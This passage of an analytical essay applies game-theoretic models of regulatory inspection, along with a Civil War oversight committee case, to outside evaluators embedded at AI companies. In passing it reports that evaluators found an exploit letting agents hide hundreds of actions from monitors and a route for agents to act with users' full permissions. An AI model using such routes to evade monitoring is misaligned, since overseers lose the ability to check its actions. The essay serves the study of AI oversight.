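Scholz's figures give a threshold of 0.5. He thought nearly all companies would clear it, because a company that pays 20% a year for capital has a weight of about 0.8. But a high weight makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two sides that distrust each other from the start can keep concealing and punishing indefinitely, because neither gains by stopping first.

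A short pilot can still meet the threshold for cooperation. Apollo Research's term at OpenAI lasts four months. At the same cost of capital, OpenAI would value a payoff four months away at about 93% of the same payoff today, so it would have a reason to cooperate if it saw at least a 36% chance of another term.

A pilot that both sides know to be the last is much worse for cooperation. The weight on the next round is zero, so the company has no reason to disclose. In theory, adding a fixed number of rounds doesn't help. If both sides know there will be exactly three, they expect rivalry in the third, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the second, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in the first.

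A further weakness of a revocable pilot is that the company knows whether it plans to renew and the evaluator doesn't. If OpenAI had privately decided not to renew Apollo's term, OpenAI would know this round was the last while Apollo still treated it as a long-term partner. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant doesn't have this problem, since the owner cannot end the visits.

The threshold of one third also assumes that a company gets a payoff of only 1 in every round after a breach. An AI company can replace its evaluator with a milder one, which may leave it much better off than that. The threshold rises as the payoff after a breach rises.

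| Company's payoff per round after a breach | Weight on the next round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 3 or more | No weight is enough |

The companies' public pledges probably discourage them from dismissing all their evaluators, because journalists would notice. The pledges do much less to discourage a company from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

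An inspector also has to discover a breach before responding to it. Scholz treats slow discovery as a longer round. A company that values a payoff one year away at 80% of an immediate one values a payoff two years away at 64% and one five years away at only 33%, just under the threshold. An AI company may discount the future more steeply if it thinks that next year's lead will decide the race. If it valued a payoff one year away at 50%, it would benefit from concealing a breach if discovery took two years or more.

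### Escalation and a third party

Permanent retaliation is a poor policy in practice because, as Scholz points out, a firm that can never get off an agency's blacklist has no reason to reform. He recommends tit for tat, in which the inspector punishes a breach in the next round and cooperates again as soon as the firm does. With the payoffs above, the threshold for tit for tat is also one third.

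Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), developed the idea into a pyramid of penalties. A regulator begins with persuasion and, if that fails, moves to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. An agency that can only revoke a licence will rarely do so over a small breach, and firms know it. With smaller penalties available, the agency can answer each breach with a threat that firms believe, and can return to milder measures when the firm improves.

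AI evaluators have few ways to escalate. They can raise a problem with staff, publish a critical report within the company's redaction rules, or leave. A contract could add intermediate steps, such as a written warning to the directors, a public notice that the company has missed a deadline, and a referral to a regulator. Someone else would still have to impose the strongest sanction, since no evaluator can take away a company's right to train models.

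Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that the cooperation they recommended could turn into capture. They proposed adding a third party, usually a public interest group, with access to all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. The group could expose a regulator that had become too lenient. They recognised that firms might capture the group as well, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

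Nobody plays this role for AI companies at present. METR sees Anthropic's internal systems, but no other outside body sees both those systems and what METR decided not to pursue. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would partly fill this gap, though whoever did them would need the same confidentiality terms as METR.

### When outsiders reward one side

An inspector may want more than good behaviour from the company, such as political support, a bigger budget or a future job. Scholz adds these rewards to the inspector's payoffs. Suppose helping brings an extra 2, perhaps because companies invite friendly evaluators back. The inspector now gets 5 for helping a company that discloses and 2 for helping one that conceals, compared with 4 and 1 for punishing. With any extra reward above 1, the inspector will always help, so the company can conceal in every round and collect 4. Scholz calls this combination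 of gentle enforcement and evasive firms the equivalent of capture.

Rewarding the inspector for punishing has the opposite effect. If punishing earns it an extra 2, the inspector gets 3 even from a permanent fight, the same as from cooperation. It then has no reason to protect good relations, and a company that expects this will conceal.

### The Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War

A congressional committee from the US Civil War shows how rewarding inspectors for assigning blame can affect an inspection. Congress created the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War in December 1861, after several defeats of the Union, or northern, army. Five of its seven members were Republicans. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War*, it could "send for persons and papers" and met 272 times in four years. Like today's AI evaluators, its members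 could look at almost everything but could not give orders to the people they were inspecting, who were under President Lincoln's command.

The historian Bruce Tap argues in *The Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War* that the committee's members often reached a verdict before they heard the evidence. They wanted generals who would attack the enemy head-on, free slaves and treat the South harshly. They distrusted graduates of the military academy at West Point, many of whom were conservatives. None of the original members had significant military experience.

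The committee's treatment of Charles Stone, a conservative West Point general, is the worst example. It blamed him for the defeat at Ball's Bluff, where a senator serving as a colonel died. A witness claimed Stone had ordered the colonel to cross a river into danger, but could not produce the order. There were also rumours that Stone had communicated with the enemy. The committee passed the damaging testimony to the secretary of war, and Lincoln approved Stone's arrest. Stone spent six months in prison without a trial or a clear statement of the charges.

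In early 1864 the committee spent nearly two months trying to remove George Meade, who had won the battle of Gettysburg the previous summer, from command. Two of the main witnesses were officers with grudges against him. Daniel Sickles had exposed the army's flank at Gettysburg, and Meade had refused to give him back his command. Daniel Butterfield had lost his job as chief of staff. They testified in closed session, where Meade could not confront them, but Lincoln kept Meade in command.

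Lincoln had resisted earlier demands too. When the chairman, Benjamin Wade, told him that anyone would do as a replacement for General George McClellan, Lincoln replied that "anybody will do for you, but I must have somebody". An inspector who is not in command can recommend dismissing someone without having to find a successor, which makes harsh advice easier to give.

Secrecy made the hostility worse. The committee forbade witnesses to talk to the press, but its own members leaked the testimony of John C. Frémont, an antislavery general they admired, to the *New York Tribune*. Officers who testified therefore had to expect the committee to use their words selectively. Tap concludes that the closed sessions gave disgruntled officers a place to attack their superiors and created factions in the high command. He cites testimony for this, but the officers were already quarrelling, so nobody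 can know how they would have behaved without the committee.

Historians disagree about how much good the committee did. In *The Joint Committee*, James Robertson (1997) called it "full of bluster and short on accomplishment". The Senate Historical Office concedes that Lincoln largely ignored the committee's advice on McClellan, but credits its reports with preserving accounts of the war that would otherwise have been lost.

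The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* judges the committee most favourably. It says the administration almost always granted the committee's requests for documents, and Democrats and Republicans agreed on nearly every report. It quotes the writer Fergus Bordewich, who called the committee "the driving engine of congressional war policy". But it acknowledges that the committee often treated witnesses unfairly, denying them lawyers and relying on hearsay. The Levin Center promotes congressional oversight and the Historical Office belongs to the Senate, so both have some reason to think well of congressional investigators.

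Some earlier historians blamed the harm the committee did on fanaticism or vindictiveness, while Tap blames the members' ignorance of military matters, according to Open Library's description of his book. His own account of the Stone and Frémont cases suggests that political prejudice mattered as well. Ignorance explains why the members misjudged battles, but not why their mistakes so regularly favoured antislavery generals.

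Favourable and unfavourable verdicts on the committee mostly concern different parts of its work. It did well when it recorded facts that ordinary witnesses could describe. In 1864 it interviewed survivors of the massacre of Black soldiers at Fort Pillow, and it later condemned American troops for killing peaceful Native Americans at Sand Creek. After members visited a squalid army hospital camp, they pressed the secretary of war to build proper housing and appoint an inspector. The committee did badly when it judged strategy and loyalty. Harry Truman, who led a Senate inquiry into military spending during the Second World War, cited the committee as an example of what to avoid and stayed away from strategy.

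AI evaluators know far more about their subject than the committee knew about war, but their methods are more settled for some questions, such as whether a monitor was running, than for others, such as whether a model has hidden aims. The committee's record suggests that evaluators are more likely to provoke conflict over questions where their methods are less settled, and that they should show their evidence before blaming anyone.

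### METR and the price of goodwill

The clearest evidence in AI that inspectors have an outside incentive to stay friendly with companies comes from METR, which admits that its need for good relationships with them affected the design of its Frontier Risk Report and the judgement calls it made. METR also says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

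METR has therefore shown that the pressure exists and changed some decisions, but not that it changed any of METR's conclusions, which METR stands by. In the game's terms, the reward for friendliness seems large enough to decide close calls but too small to make METR help a company regardless of what it does. METR left out some unflattering claims, but it still published its warning about rogue deployments.

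METR hasn't lost its access at Anthropic over criticism either. The company gave METR its broadest access in October 2026, after METR had found part of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. This is mildly reassuring, but METR had agreed with the report's conclusion, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called a model too dangerous to release.

The three-week pilot at OpenAI looks more like the cooperative case. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research saw internal code and documentation, under escort and on devices that stayed on the premises. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI disclosed its system, received detailed help and said the findings had strengthened its safeguards.

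Outsiders can't tell whether this was accountability, because the patches are unverified and only a summary was published. A captured evaluator could have accepted the same terms, although it probably wouldn't have written a 61-page report documenting many flaws.

### Contact lists and competing inspectors

OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo affects how soon an evaluator can discover concealment. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a story republished by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help outside researchers to "find your blind spots". Suppose 20 of the 200 people on a team know about a broken test. An evaluator that interviews ten people chosen at random has about a two in three chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be zero.

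Nobody has shown that OpenAI uses its list to hide anything, and an honest company might want one to prevent leaks. But the list makes honesty harder to verify. OpenAI could keep most of it and still let Apollo draw a few names at random from the relevant teams, excluding people who work on the most sensitive designs. Some of those drawn might refuse to talk after the October dismissals, but Apollo would learn something even from a high rate of refusals.

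Having several inspectors can also weaken the threat that makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a company meets four evaluators in turn, each of which begins by trusting it. If they share no information, it can conceal every time and collect 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, compared with 12 for disclosing. If the first evaluator warns the others, concealing brings only 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Whether evaluators can tell one another how a company has behaved therefore matters more than their reputations for toughness, and their confidentiality agreements may prevent them from doing so.

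The example doesn't describe what OpenAI is doing, because its four evaluators work at roughly the same time and mostly on different questions. But the differences in their terms are on record, and the terms of Anthropic's evaluators differ too. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work but has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

Such differences plausibly push evaluators to accept weaker terms, though this is only an inference. An evaluator knows that if it asks for too much, the company can turn to other partners. A public record of each evaluator's terms would help, because an evaluator could then ask for the best terms the company had already given another evaluator.

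Competition could also make evaluators more honest. If two of them examine the same claim, one that softens its findings risks being contradicted by the other. Ayres and Braithwaite gave their third party roughly this role. The evaluators' tasks have to overlap for this to work. METR and Apollo come closest at OpenAI, since both are looking at how training affects misaligned behaviour.

### Rivals as a reason to withhold

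Companies often cite competitors when they withhold information, as Anthropic did in November to justify its redactions. If disclosure does help competitors, the company's payoff from mutual cooperation is lower. If that payoff falls from 3 to 2, the company must give the next round a weight of at least two thirds for cooperation to last, twice the earlier threshold. If it falls to 1, cooperation is no better for the company than a permanent fight.

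The companies' statements are on record, but the size of the cost is a guess. One way to test their sincerity would be to let them disclose without the commercial risk, for example to a government institute that can keep secrets and doesn't work with their competitors. A company that refused this too would probably have another motive.

An inspection rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being inspected, since each would learn as much about its rivals as they learned about it. Such a rule would matter most for companies that are behind. Scholz cites research in which firms that had fallen behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. Anthropic and OpenAI, which admitted embedded evaluators first, are both leaders, so their relative openness may not predict how a struggling competitor would behave.

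Disclosure also has commercial benefits. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that models going rogue are "an actual business risk". If an evaluator's warning saves a company from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the company may do better by disclosing even in a single round. In the table, the payoff for disclosure with help would then rise from 3 to above 4. OpenAI and Anthropic have had recent reasons to consider this, but a company that hasn't had a serious incident may still think it would do better by concealing.

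The companies can also negotiate as a group. Scholz observes that a well-organised industry facing an isolated regulator can offer to cooperate at a lower standard, and that the regulator may accept because it would otherwise have to fight the whole industry. Under the White House Accord, the leading developers meet regularly to set the standards that auditors will apply. The evaluators' open letter on independence is their own attempt to bargain as a group, but its signatories can't stop an evaluator that didn't sign from accepting weaker terms.
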